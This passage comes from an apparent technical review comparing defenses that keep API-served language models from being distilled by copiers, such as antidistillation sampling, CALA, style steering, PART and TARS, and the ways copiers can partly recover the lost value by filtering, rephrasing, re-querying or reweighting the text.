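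| | DOGe | Reinforcement fine-tuning | CALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The output layer | The teacher, through small added matrices | Nothing in the teacher; an adapter corrects its logits |
| Training text | Replies saved from the original teacher | Replies the teacher writes during training | Replies saved from the original teacher |
| Source of the protection | Distance from a proxy | Distance from a proxy | Closeness to a slightly worsened proxy |
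| What preserves accuracy | Imitation of the saved replies | A reward for right answers and a penalty for drift | Closeness to the original predictions |
| Proxy's vocabulary | Must match the teacher's | Can differ | Must match the teacher's |
| Changing the strength | Retrain | Retrain | Turn a dial |
| How the test students learned | From text | From the teacher's probabilities | From text |

For an API provider, CALA has the best evidence of the three. Its creators tested it on students that saw only text, repeated the main experiment, and reported how the student performed without distillation. Reinforcement fine-tuning has the most sensible way of protecting accuracy and by far the largest effects, but they were measured on a different kind of student. The logit matrix of Fang and colleagues has the same limitation.

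All three methods depend on a proxy model, and none of the experiments shows how badly they can fail because of it. Dao and colleagues got a similar tradeoff with a proxy twice the size, but both proxies were Qwen2.5 models. DOGe also tested a second proxy from the same model family as its first.

To harm the student, DOGe and undistillable reinforcement fine-tuning push the teacher away from a small model, while CALA pulls the teacher toward one. Yet when Zhan and colleagues set η to −1 to pull their Qwen teacher toward its proxy, the student improved from 50.2% to 61.5% on BigMath. The reward for right answers may explain the difference. Lei and colleagues pulled a teacher toward its student without such a reward, by directly matching probabilities. The student's accuracy on puzzles about dates rose at first from 30.2% to 38.5%, but with further training the teacher fell from 59.2% to 43.8%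 and its student fell to 29.0%. A teacher seems to teach well when it adopts a small model's style but keeps its own knowledge, and badly when it also adopts the small model's mistakes, but its distance from a proxy can't distinguish the two cases.

None of the three methods measures the harm to a student during training. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related problem, protecting published text from people who would fine-tune models on it. It uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriter, which produces several versions of a small batch of examples. The system fine-tunes a stand-in model on each version and measures that model's error on clean examples. A version gets a higher reward the more it increases this error compared with training on the original batch. It loses reward if its meaning drifts too far from the original or if it becomes much less natural,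 as measured by another model's perplexity.

Zhao and colleagues rewrite only the prompts and leave the answers unchanged, whereas a provider controls only the answers because the copier supplies the prompts. The same reward could in principle train a teacher, but each candidate batch would need its own fine-tuning run. The reward would also measure the harm after one small batch, long before a copier's student has finished training.

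## How does such training compare with altering text during or after generation?

A provider can also alter the teacher's text without changing its training, either token by token during generation or by editing the finished reply. A defense that acts during generation makes the teacher reach its answer through altered reasoning, as DOGe and CALA do, while editing the finished reply can leave the answer unchanged.

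### Choosing tokens that would harm a student

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the best-known defense that works during generation. They use a proxy student and a loss ℓ, which measures how badly the proxy predicts a held-out set of the teacher's solutions. For every candidate token, they want to know how much ℓ would rise if the proxy took one small training step on that token. Call this quantity Δ. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

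exp( ln p_T / τ + λ · Δ )

where p_T is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defense. Tokens that would harm the proxy get a bonus, and tokens that would help it get a penalty.

Computing Δ literally would take a training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the reply. For a small step, however, the change in the loss is proportional to an inner product of two gradients:

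Δ ≈ ∇ℓ · ∇ln p_P

Here p_P is the proxy's probability for the token. The first gradient is the same for every token, so the defender can compute it once. The second still differs from token to token, but the inner product has another meaning that makes it cheap to compute. It is also the rate at which ln p_P changes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction of ∇ℓ. Savani and colleagues therefore save two copies of the proxy, one moved a small distance ε up the loss gradient and one moved the same distance down, and compare their probabilities p₊ and p₋:

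Δ ≈ (ln p₊ − ln p₋) / 2ε

One pass through each copy gives Δ for every token in the vocabulary. The first copy is slightly worse at the task and the second slightly better, so the defense favors tokens that the worse copy is more likely to generate than the better copy.

In the apple problem, the teacher gives "so", "which" and "and" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the worse copy gives them 0.697, 0.202 and 0.101, and the better copy 0.703, 0.198 and 0.099, then with ε = 0.01 the values of Δ are −0.43, 1.00 and 1.00. At λ = 1 and a temperature of 1, the teacher's probabilities become 0.26, 0.55 and 0.18. The most likely word changes from "so" to "which", even though the two copies' probabilities differ by at most 0.006.

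Savani and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. On GSM8K, the method lowered the student's accuracy from 65% to 56% while lowering the teacher's from 90% to 89%. Raising the sampling temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same amount did not hurt the student. Pushing the student below its score without distillation required lowering the teacher's accuracy to about 70% with the method, and to 20% with temperature alone. During training, the student's loss fell on the altered text but rose on held-out solutions.

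Later tests found a worse trade-off between hurting the student and preserving the teacher's accuracy. In Dao and colleagues' comparison with CALA, the mildest setting didn't hurt the student. In Allouah and colleagues' test, the student fell from about 57% to 34%, but the teacher lost five points. They needed a λ of 0.052 to bring the teacher to 82%, about twenty times the value Savani and colleagues needed for the same accuracy with the same teacher and proxy. So, as with DOGe, a provider can't simply copy a published setting. The usable range of λ can also be narrow. With Gemma-3-12b-it as the teacher, Ngo and Chattopadhyay saw pronounced degeneration when they raised λ from 0.015 to 0.017.

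Customers would notice the stronger settings. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, a teacher with 71% accuracy is given a problem about a painter's sales. Its reasoning consists of the word "fiber" repeated several times and a refusal to help with painting charges, but it then solves the problem correctly. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that even at their mildest setting, 10.4% of replies contained repetition loops and 19.5% had no final answer.

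The method is also slow, because both copies of the proxy have to process every token. Allouah and colleagues found that generation took 2.9 times as long on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH. Ngo and Chattopadhyay couldn't run it on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and needed almost 25 hours to generate 7,473 replies, compared with just over two hours for their own defense.

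Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper relative called Product-of-Experts, which multiplies the teacher's probabilities by those of an ordinary proxy:

p ∝ p_T^(1−γ) · p_P^γ

If the proxy gives the three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then at γ = 0.65 the teacher's probabilities become 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10, which lie between the two models' own values. The defense needs no gradients, but it runs the proxy once per token, so generation took 1.6 times as long on GSM8K and 2.3 times as long on MATH. When the teacher scored 81.6%, a student trained on the text as received scored 39%, only a little more than under antidistillation sampling. This supports the suspicion that much of CALA's effect comes from making a strong teacher write like a weak model, since that is all Product-of-Experts does.

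### Steering the style for suspected copiers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay avoid the proxy by changing how the teacher writes. They had Gemma-3-12b-it answer 200 questions normally and again in an unhelpful style, averaged its hidden states over each reply, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector, a direction in the hidden states associated with the unhelpful style. During generation, they add it at two of the model's 48 layers, scaled to 3% to 10% of the hidden state's size.

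They use four styles and pick one at random for each request:

- Scratchpad replies think aloud in terse, informal prose.
- Distractor replies begin with an unrelated topic before turning to the problem.
- Dead-end replies first reach a wrong answer and then retract it.
- Jargon replies use dense technical vocabulary.

Making all the steering vectors took under five minutes. A provider could instead ask for the same styles in a hidden prompt, but a copier can write a prompt that overrides it. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay told the teacher model to use only simple English, it stopped using jargon if a prompt had set that style, but not if steering had.

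With the four styles mixed evenly, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B also lost 9 to 11% on GSM8K relative to clean students, as Phi-4-mini did in the comparison with DOGe. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini lost 10 to 12%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.7%. The effect on multiple-choice tests was much smaller. Distraction alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32%, again relative to clean students, and the teacher was more accurate in this style than in the other three. A provider could therefore get more protection by using distraction more often, but the best choice varied with the student and the test.

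Ordinary customers get unsteered replies unless the detector mistakes them for copiers. To test how much the defense depends on detection, Ngo and Chattopadhyay steered only part of the students' training text. The students did about as well with 25% or 50% of the text steered as with none, and were clearly worse only at 75%. A copier who spreads queries over many accounts and gets half of the queries past the detector would therefore lose almost nothing.

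Lowering the detector's threshold would flag more copiers but also more honest customers. If a service had 100,000 customers, 100 of them copiers, a detector that caught 90% of copiers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers. The honest customers would get digressions and false starts without knowing why, and some would get wrong answers. In one steered reply, the teacher rounded too early and gave $9.96 instead of $10.

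A provider with a good detector could also spare honest users without steering, by using antidistillation sampling, CALA or an editor only on the same suspects. Hartman and colleagues mention a newer method, LADS, that aims to avoid the tradeoff. It uses the same random choices for similar prompts across accounts, so no single customer sees any disruption, but a copier with many accounts presumably gets less varied training data.

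### Which edits to finished text make a difference?

The simplest edits don't rely on a theory of how students learn. Jiang ran nine tests of such edits with the same teacher and student, including the one that removed the working from Qwen3-14B's replies. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts once, and Jiang applied each defense to the saved replies, so differences between students didn't come from variation in the teacher's original replies. The table shows five of the ten conditions. HumanEval+ is a set of programming problems, and MT-Bench tests conversation, with a judge model scoring from 1 to 10. The other scores are percentages.

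| Edit | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| 30% of answers corrupted | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Paraphrasing barely affected the student, and the small gain at the strongest setting is well within chance on 500 problems. It hurt customers, because the paraphraser sometimes broke code, and the teacher's programming score fell by 12%. The paraphraser was a second copy of the student's starting model, which may have made the text easier for the student to imitate. Corrupting answers mainly made the student worse at conversation. Removing the reasoning was the only method that caused a large loss, cutting the student's mathematics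 score to 0.463 times the clean student's.

Jiang doesn't report a score for the student before distillation, when the student was already a capable model. If distillation added little to its abilities, the weak defenses had little improvement to prevent. The test also covers only one pair of closely related models.

The last figure in the table is also odd. Deleting a teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished answering can't change its answer, so its score should have stayed at 78.4%. The fall to 12.6% suggests that the edit also deleted many answers or left them in a form the scoring program couldn't read. If the training data had the same fault, the student's 31.4% overstates the effect of removing the reasoning alone.

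Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning text from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It scored 52 to 55% on GSM8K, compared with 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. The difference was much smaller on MATH, where it scored 12 to 16% with the reasoning text and 11% without it.

### Rearranging the argument

Paraphrasing changes the words but mostly keeps the order of the steps. Li, Cao and colleagues found that shuffling the steps of a trace eliminated the student's entire gain, but a shuffled trace is useless to a reader. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, looked for a reordering that people can still follow. Their method, PART, removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps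 that support it. In an invented example, "Hmm, 3 bags of 4, so let me multiply, which gives 12 apples" would become "There are 12 apples, since 3 bags of 4 give 3 × 4 = 12."

People often read arguments in this order, as when a mathematician states a lemma before proving it. A language model that writes in this order has to produce the 12 before it has done the multiplication. For hard problems, where the model can't find the result in a single step, this should teach the student to guess.

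The case for removing self-talk rests on the size of the training updates. The squared length of a token's gradient with respect to the student's logits is

Σᵢ (pᵢ − eᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the student's probability for token i, and eᵢ is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all others. With only two possible tokens, a training token with a probability of 0.95 gives 0.005, and one with a probability of 0.05 gives 1.805. Students rarely expect words like "Hmm", so these words cause large updates even though they carry little information. But a large update can also be a useless one. When Li, Cao and colleagues removed all sentences with words like "wait", their student lost only about three points, compared with ten for shuffling. The change of order therefore probably does most of the work in PART, though Ding and colleagues report only the combined effect.

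They trained students on about 17,000 traces and averaged their scores over tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Student | Original traces | PART traces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 42.3 | −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.0 | 35.8 | −10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.8 | 49.8 | −11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8 | 63.7 | −6.1 |

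These students are among the largest in any of the experiments, and their scores fell on every test. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the 32B student's score fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. Students trained on many PART traces still did worse than students trained on fewer original ones, so more data didn't make up for the edits.

The share of the students' gain that PART removed is uncertain without their scores from before training. Lippmann and Yang's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 76.8% on MATH-500 before training on traces. If Ding and colleagues' student started near that level, it rose to 92.7% with the original traces and 89.7% with PART, so it kept about four-fifths of its gain.

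For PART, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a set of traces, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do the same. Running that model adds only about 4% to the computation of a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1. In a small survey, 31 people made 124 comparisons between versions of a trace, and most found PART's version about as informative as the original. The survey measured only informativeness, so it doesn't show whether the reordered reasoning was as easy to check.

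### Deleting key sentences

Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead of moving them. Their method, TARS, looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. It runs the finished trace through the teacher again and measures attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier text to later text. Some parts of the model concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and TARS gives those sentences high scores.

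TARS then deletes up to k sentences. It starts with admissions of uncertainty such as "Wait, I made a mistake", then moves to plans and then self-checks, deleting the highest-scoring sentences in each group first. It always keeps the problem statement and the final answer. The early deletions therefore mostly remove remarks about how the reasoning is going and leave the calculations in place.

Students lost more accuracy as k increased. Hartman and colleagues attribute this to the choice of sentences, after a control experiment in which they deleted sentences at random. TARS needs no proxy, and a provider can change k at any time. The teacher's accuracy is the same at every k because TARS does not change the answer.

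The deletions make the reasoning worse, according to ratings by a judge model. On MATH, the average rating fell from 4.62 out of 5 to 4.34 with five deletions and to 2.56 with 30. GSM8K problems need shorter solutions, so the same number of deletions does more damage. The average rating there fell from 4.89 to 4.68 with five deletions, 3.12 with ten and 1.06 with 30. A fixed number of deletions, k, therefore makes little sense for a service that gets both easy and hard questions, and a provider would have to set k as a share of the trace.

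### Rewriting the whole trace, and what accuracy misses

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* gives a second language model much more freedom to change the trace. The simplest version instructs this rewriter to make the trace less useful for training. A stronger version searches for a better instruction. An optimizer model proposes several candidates, and the program scores each one by rewriting a set of traces, training proxy students on them and measuring how far their accuracy falls below that of students trained on unaltered traces. The optimizer then uses the scores to propose new candidates.

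This search tests the harm to a student directly, which none of the trained-in defenses does. It is feasible because an instruction is short and the provider needs to find only one. *Trace Rewriting* also tried using gradients from a proxy to change the tokens directly, but the instructions worked much better.

The best rewriting instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% and brought it below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The GSM8K result is more impressive because small students score low on MATH anyway. The rewriter also corrected the teacher's mistakes, which raised teacher accuracy by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. But the teacher had 7 billion parameters, while the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, so it shouldn't expect this improvement.

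When Allouah and colleagues tested a rewriting defense of this kind, the median trace shrank from 240 words to 2, too few to preserve the old trace's meaning as *Trace Rewriting* requires. If the rewriter did the same in the original experiments, much of the harm to student models came from removing the reasoning, which a provider can do without a second model.

Accuracy can't reveal such a loss, because the scoring program checks only the final answer. A two-word trace, a page of repeated "fiber" and a careful proof all get full marks if the final number is correct. Answer forcing hides even more of the loss, as it did with DOGe. A customer needs the reasoning to learn a method, find a mistake or decide whether to trust the answer.

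Allouah and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate whether a reader could identify and check each step, regardless of the trace's length or style. Product-of-Experts traces got more high ratings than those from antidistillation sampling. A person who rated 30 traces without knowing which teacher had written them agreed fairly well with Claude. A model judge like this is a better measure of what customers lose, but a provider should also count words and missing answers, since counting needs no judge and would have revealed the two-word traces immediately.

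### Training against editing

For a provider that serves its model through an API, editing has so far worked better than training against a copier who trains on the text as received. PART lowered average student scores by 6 to 11 points without changing the teacher's answers. CALA lowered its student's score by about 5 points, but the teacher's score fell by 6. The comparison is rough because the students, tests and traces were different. Copiers who suspect an edit may also try to reverse it.

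Trained-in resistance still has a practical advantage. With DOGe and CALA, the provider can send each token to the customer as soon as the teacher generates it, whereas an editor can't start until at least a section of the reasoning is complete. But the provider can turn an editor off for any customer and replace it without retraining the teacher, so a mistake in its design is much easier to fix.

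The table lists the trained-in methods first. The column on sparing honest users shows what the provider would have to switch, because most methods can spare these users only if the provider can tell them from copiers.

| Method | Serving cost | Needs a proxy? | How to spare honest users | Changing the strength | Damage to readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGe | None per token, but replies can be several times longer | In training | Swap the output layer | Retrain | Slight to severe, depending on the setting |
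| Reinforcement fine-tuning | None per token | In training | Switch off the added matrices | Retrain | Severe in published examples |
| CALA | About 22% more time | In training | Set the dial to zero | Turn a dial | Slight at mild settings, clear at strong ones |
| Antidistillation sampling | About 3 to 4 times the generation time | At every token | Set λ to zero | Change λ | Severe at strong settings |
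| Product-of-Experts | About 1.6 to 2.3 times the generation time | At every token | Set γ to zero | Change γ | Less than antidistillation sampling |
| Style steering | About 18% more time, mostly from longer replies | No | Leave out the vector | Change the styles or their strength | Deliberate digressions and false starts |
| PART | About 4% more computation | No | Skip the edit | Fixed edits | Slight, with most information kept |
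| Trace rewriting | A second model rewrites every trace | To choose the instruction | Skip the edit | Change the instruction | Up to near-total loss of the trace |
| Key-sentence removal | One extra pass over each finished trace, plus sorting its sentences | No | Skip the edit | Change the number of deletions | Slight for a few deletions, severe for many |
| Removing the reasoning | Almost none | No | Skip the edit | On or off | Total |

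## Can a copier recover the lost value by paraphrasing, filtering or reweighting the text?

Most of the student scores so far come from naive copiers. An adaptive copier can process the saved text before training on it. How much this helps depends on what the defense did to the text. Suppose the original reply was "3 bags of 4 apples make 12 apples." One defense turns it into "3 bags of 4 fiber fiber apples make 12 apples", and another shortens it to "12 apples." A copier can repair the first by deleting the two extra words. Cleaning can't restore the multiplication missing from the second, though a model that can multiply could write it again.

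Paraphrasing means having a model rewrite each reply to try to remove the odd wording while keeping the content. Filtering removes text that looks damaged. Reweighting keeps all the text but makes the student learn more from the replies that help it most.

### When does paraphrasing help?

Paraphrasing seems to do little harm to replies from an undefended teacher. When Jiang paraphrased such replies, the student's mathematics score hardly changed, so a copier risks little by paraphrasing everything.

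Whether paraphrasing repairs damaged text depends on the paraphraser. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested two on traces to which their own style steering had added digressions, false starts and jargon. The first, DIPPER, is an older model built for paraphrasing, which replaces words and reorders sentences within a paragraph. They chose it as a stronger test than Parrot, the sentence-by-sentence paraphraser used in *Trace Rewriting*, but students trained on DIPPER's versions still did poorly on GSM8K. The second, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is a general-purpose language model. They told it to tidy each trace without changing the facts or steps, and students learned easily from its versions.

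The difference probably arises because DIPPER paraphrases irrelevant digressions as faithfully as the solution, while a capable language model can identify and cut them. DIPPER may also do harm by reordering the text, since students learn badly from shuffled steps. After a language model rewrote the text, students learned better from the digressing, dead-end and jargon styles than from the terse scratchpad style. Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute this to length, because the wordier styles gave the rewriter more detail to keep.

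However, the rewriter was larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher and all the students, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay noticed that it could alter the chain of reasoning. Some of what the students learned may therefore have come from the rewriter. A student trained on the rewriter's own solutions would show how much, but the comparison doesn't include one. Someone copying a frontier model would have to use a rewriter weaker than the teacher. A weaker rewriter may still be able to cut digressions, which takes less skill than solving the problem.

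A much weaker rewriter was enough to repair text from antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues had the student's own starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, rephrase the traces before the student trained on them. Without rephrasing, a defense that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% lowered the student's by about 40%. With rephrasing, the student lost only about as much as the teacher, as long as the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. Under stronger defenses, the student's accuracy leveled off at around 40%. Dao and colleagues measured 43.5% for the same model without distillation, so under those defenses the student was probably learning mainly from its own writing.

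A three-billion-parameter model can do this job because removing strings of nonsense doesn't require understanding the problem.

Most of the published GSM8K traces from the rewriting defense in *Trace Rewriting* are only a few words long, so a copier has much less text to paraphrase and would need a model to write the missing steps. Allouah and colleagues report that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov have trained a model to do something similar, reconstructing detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers that a commercial model reveals. But a copier's model can presumably reconstruct only reasoning it can follow, which may not be enough on the hardest problems.

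### Deleting noise or dropping replies

A copier can also remove the damage without rewriting anything. Libon and colleagues used a simple program to delete repeated characters, lines and phrases from the traces, which requires no extra queries or knowledge of the defense. At the stronger defense settings they tested, students trained on the raw traces did worse than with no distillation. Students trained on the cleaned traces did better than with no distillation at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

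They got a further improvement by having GPT-4o mini mark noisy tokens for deletion. It could only delete, so it couldn't add knowledge of its own, which makes this cleaner evidence of recovery than a rewriting test. Three other steps did not help much:

- Dropping traces with wrong answers produced only a marginal gain.
- Inserting phrases such as "hmm" and "wait", the reverse of what PART removes, added little to deletion. They tried this only on text from antidistillation sampling, so it says little about whether a copier could undo PART.
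- Deleting the tokens that the student's starting model found most surprising made the result worse. A student is also surprised by steps it has yet to learn, so this filter probably removed useful content along with the noise.

Dropping whole replies was less effective than deleting the noise inside them. Allouah and colleagues removed every trace that contained an unexpected script or a long run of one repeated token. This raised the GSM8K score of a student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling from 32.7% to 35.3%, and that of a student trained on traces from Product-of-Experts, their own defense, from 31.1% to 36.5%. The two teams used different settings, but another important difference is that dropping a damaged trace also discards the complete solution it often contains. A filter for long runs also misses the single stray words scattered through the other traces.

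CALA is the trained-in defense with the clearest filtering test. Dao and colleagues used the student's starting model to measure each trace's perplexity and dropped the most surprising 20%. They did the same with text from antidistillation sampling at about the same teacher accuracy. The scores are percentages on GSM8K:

| Teacher accuracy (CALA / antidistillation sampling) | CALA student, unfiltered | CALA student, filtered | Antidistillation sampling student, unfiltered | Antidistillation sampling student, filtered |
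|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7 / 89.7 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| 83.5 / 84.0 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 79.2 / 78.9 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| 65.1 / 64.8 | 34.2 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

The filter recovered more as CALA's strength increased. At the mildest setting, filtering raised the student's score by less than a point, but there was hardly any protection to undo. The third row matters more to a provider who wants substantial protection. In the same set of single runs, a student trained on an undefended teacher's text scored 59.7%, 16.2 points above the 43.5% it scored before that training. CALA removed 77% of that gain when the copier didn't filter the text, but only 49% when the copier did.

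The 10.4-point recovery at the strongest setting is less certain. Three runs without the filter at that setting averaged 39.2%, so about half of the apparent recovery may be chance. The student trained on filtered traces also scored only a point above the untouched model, so the copier gained almost nothing from distillation. The table doesn't include a student trained on filtered traces from an undefended teacher, which would show whether dropping the most surprising traces helps even when no one has tampered with them.

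The filter did little against antidistillation sampling, even though its damage is easier to see than CALA's, probably because repetition lowers a trace's perplexity, as it did for DOGe. Hartman and colleagues found that strong antidistillation sampling on GSM8K produced text with 9 to 18% lower perplexity than undefended text. A filter that drops surprising traces would therefore keep many of the repetitive ones. Their own defense, TARS, raised perplexity by 65% even with only five deletions, because the remaining sentences no longer follow smoothly. A copier could easily detect TARS with a perplexity check, but that alone wouldn't restore the deleted sentences.

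### Asking the teacher again

A copier who can make more queries can ask the same question several times and keep the best reply. Libon and colleagues resent a prompt up to two times whenever the answer was wrong. With a fixed number of queries, this made little difference because each repeat left another prompt unasked. When they used twice as many queries as prompts and deleted repetitions, the student nearly matched a clean student at the three mildest of five settings.

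They also propose a fair way to set the budget. If a defended teacher solves a problem only half the time, a customer who needs the right answer will ask twice on average, and a provider can't reasonably assume that a copier asks less often. The more the defense hurts customers, the larger this budget gets. With it, the student also came close to a clean student's score at the stronger settings. But the copier has to know which answers are wrong. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but a copier with new questions would need another check, such as whether several replies agree.

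Some APIs let the customer supply the opening words of a reply. When Libon and colleagues fixed a single ordinary opening word, the student gained about 5 more points. Antidistillation sampling changes the top token most easily where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, and fixing the opening word made the later predictions more certain. CALA also concentrates on uncertain positions, so a supplied opening might weaken it too, but Dao and colleagues didn't test that.

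Hartman and colleagues tested a copier who asked the teacher the same question four times and kept the longest reply, on the theory that it had lost the least. This clearly improved students trained on text from antidistillation sampling, but students trained on TARS text did not improve, and some got worse. This is a rather weak attack on TARS, though, because TARS deletes the same kinds of sentences from every reply. All four replies therefore have similar gaps, and the longest may just be the wordiest. Merging the four replies, or having another model fill the gaps, would be a harder test.

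### Giving useful replies more weight

Allouah and colleagues worked out what a copier should do with text that is already saved. In their game, the copier shifts weight among the released replies, within the limit on KL divergence, to get training data with the highest average value. They define the value v of a reply as roughly how much a small training step on it would reduce the student's loss on a separate set of problems:

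v = −∇ℓ · ∇ln p_S

Here ℓ is that loss and p_S is the student's probability for the whole reply. The best the copier can do is multiply each reply's weight by

exp(η · v)

where η is larger when the limit is looser. At η = 0, every reply counts equally and the copier is naive. Suppose η is 0.5 and three replies have values of 4, 2 and −2. Their weights come out at 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 instead of a third each, a KL divergence of 0.38 from equal weights. A clear solution might be the reply with a value of 4, and one that dissolves into "raiding raiding raiding" the reply with −2.

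The program scores replies in small batches and recomputes the values as the student learns, which takes extra computing but no extra queries. To measure the loss, the copier also needs good solutions to the separate problems. Allouah and colleagues set aside 2,246 GSM8K problems for this and used 5,238 for training. Reweighting lets some information from those solutions reach the student, so a useful control would be a student trained directly on them as well as on the replies.

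The defender's best response multiplies the original teacher's probability for each reply by exp(−λ · v), which is the copier's weighting with the sign reversed. With value defined this way, this is the principle behind antidistillation sampling. If both sides measured value identically and the copier set η equal to λ, the two factors would cancel, and with enough replies the copier would be training on the original teacher's distribution. In practice the cancellation is only partial, because the defender uses a proxy student and works token by token. The copier measures value more accurately because it uses the actual student.

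These are the main results, in percent accuracy, averaged over three runs with the same Llama-3.2-3B student:

| Test | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Undefended | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 |
| MATH | Undefended | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 |
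| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 |

Reweighting did not improve students trained on an undefended teacher's text, which is good evidence that it undoes the defense and isn't just a better way to train. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered a naive copier's score by 23 points, but a copier who reweighted lost only about 5, the same as the provider's customers, and few providers would accept that trade. Allouah and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on what a copier can recover, because the copier they tested sent no new queries and did not rewrite the text.

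In a side test, the defender used a proxy of 1.5 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Antidistillation sampling at its old strength then lowered the teacher's accuracy to 21%, so the sampling had to be retuned. With the teacher back at about 82%, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by 11.92 points. The gain under Product-of-Experts was 7.70 points.

Reweighting also worked much better than dropping visibly damaged replies. Such filtering brought students to 35.3% and 36.5%, while reweighting the unfiltered text in the same experiment brought them to 51.0% and 49.2%. The value score can favor a reply that looks ordinary but is useful for training, whereas the filter removes only replies with obvious faults.

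### The reasoning behind Product-of-Experts

Product-of-Experts comes from the same game with a cheaper definition of value. Instead of gradients, Allouah and colleagues use the gap between the teacher and a proxy student:

v = ln p_T − ln p_P

A reply counts as valuable if the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the proxy does, since it may reflect something the teacher has learned and the student hasn't. Under this definition of value, the defender's best response is the product of the two models' probabilities described in the last section, with γ in place of λ.

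The product shows why customers also lose something. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer to 17 × 6 a probability of 0.95, while the proxy gives 0.5 each to that answer and a wrong one. At γ = 0.65, the defended teacher gives the right answer a probability of only 0.74. The defense weakens the teacher most where it is better than a small model, and customers are paying for that advantage. Zhan and colleagues' reinforcement fine-tuning does the opposite, rewarding a teacher for nearly the same gap.

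The text stays readable because each token must be plausible under both models. Product-of-Experts traces are often much shorter than the original teacher's, with most of the hesitation and repeated checking gone. Some use a different valid method. On one problem about an unknown function, the original teacher first derived a general formula, while the defended teacher substituted two numbers and got the answer directly.

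On GSM8K, reweighting recovered about 10 points under Product-of-Experts and 17 under antidistillation sampling. The gain may be smaller under Product-of-Experts because its replies vary less in quality, so the copier benefits less from favoring the better ones. The reweighted students' final scores, 49% and 52%, are too close to show that either defense is stronger, but Product-of-Experts takes much less compute to run.

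### Which tests cover defenses trained into the model?

Antidistillation sampling has been tested against adaptive copiers far more than any trained-in defense. An entry of "No known test" in the table is not evidence that a defense is strong.

| Defense | Rewriting the text | Filtering or deleting | Choosing among several replies | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGe (trained in) | No known test | Dropped broken replies, with inconsistent results | No known test | No known test |
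| Reinforcement fine-tuning (trained in) | No known test | No known test | No known test | No known test |
| CALA (trained in) | Not tested by its creators | Partial recovery at stronger settings | No known test | No known test |
| Antidistillation sampling | Large recovery | Large recovery from deletion, little from dropping replies | Near-complete recovery with enough queries | Large recovery |
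| Product-of-Experts | No known test | Small recovery | No known test | About half the loss recovered on GSM8K |
| Style steering | Strong rewriter worked, DIPPER did not | No known test | No known test | No known test |
| TARS | No known test | No known test | No recovery | No known test |

For reinforcement fine-tuning, there is no measured loss for a text-only copier to recover, because the test students learned from probabilities.

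Hartman and colleagues expect that filtering, repeated queries or a small model that flags suspicious traces would defeat DOGe, though they didn't try any of these. The kind of damage DOGe does supports their view, because deletion works well on loops and stray foreign words, and a capable rewriter could shorten needless doubt and repeated checks just as it shortened false starts.

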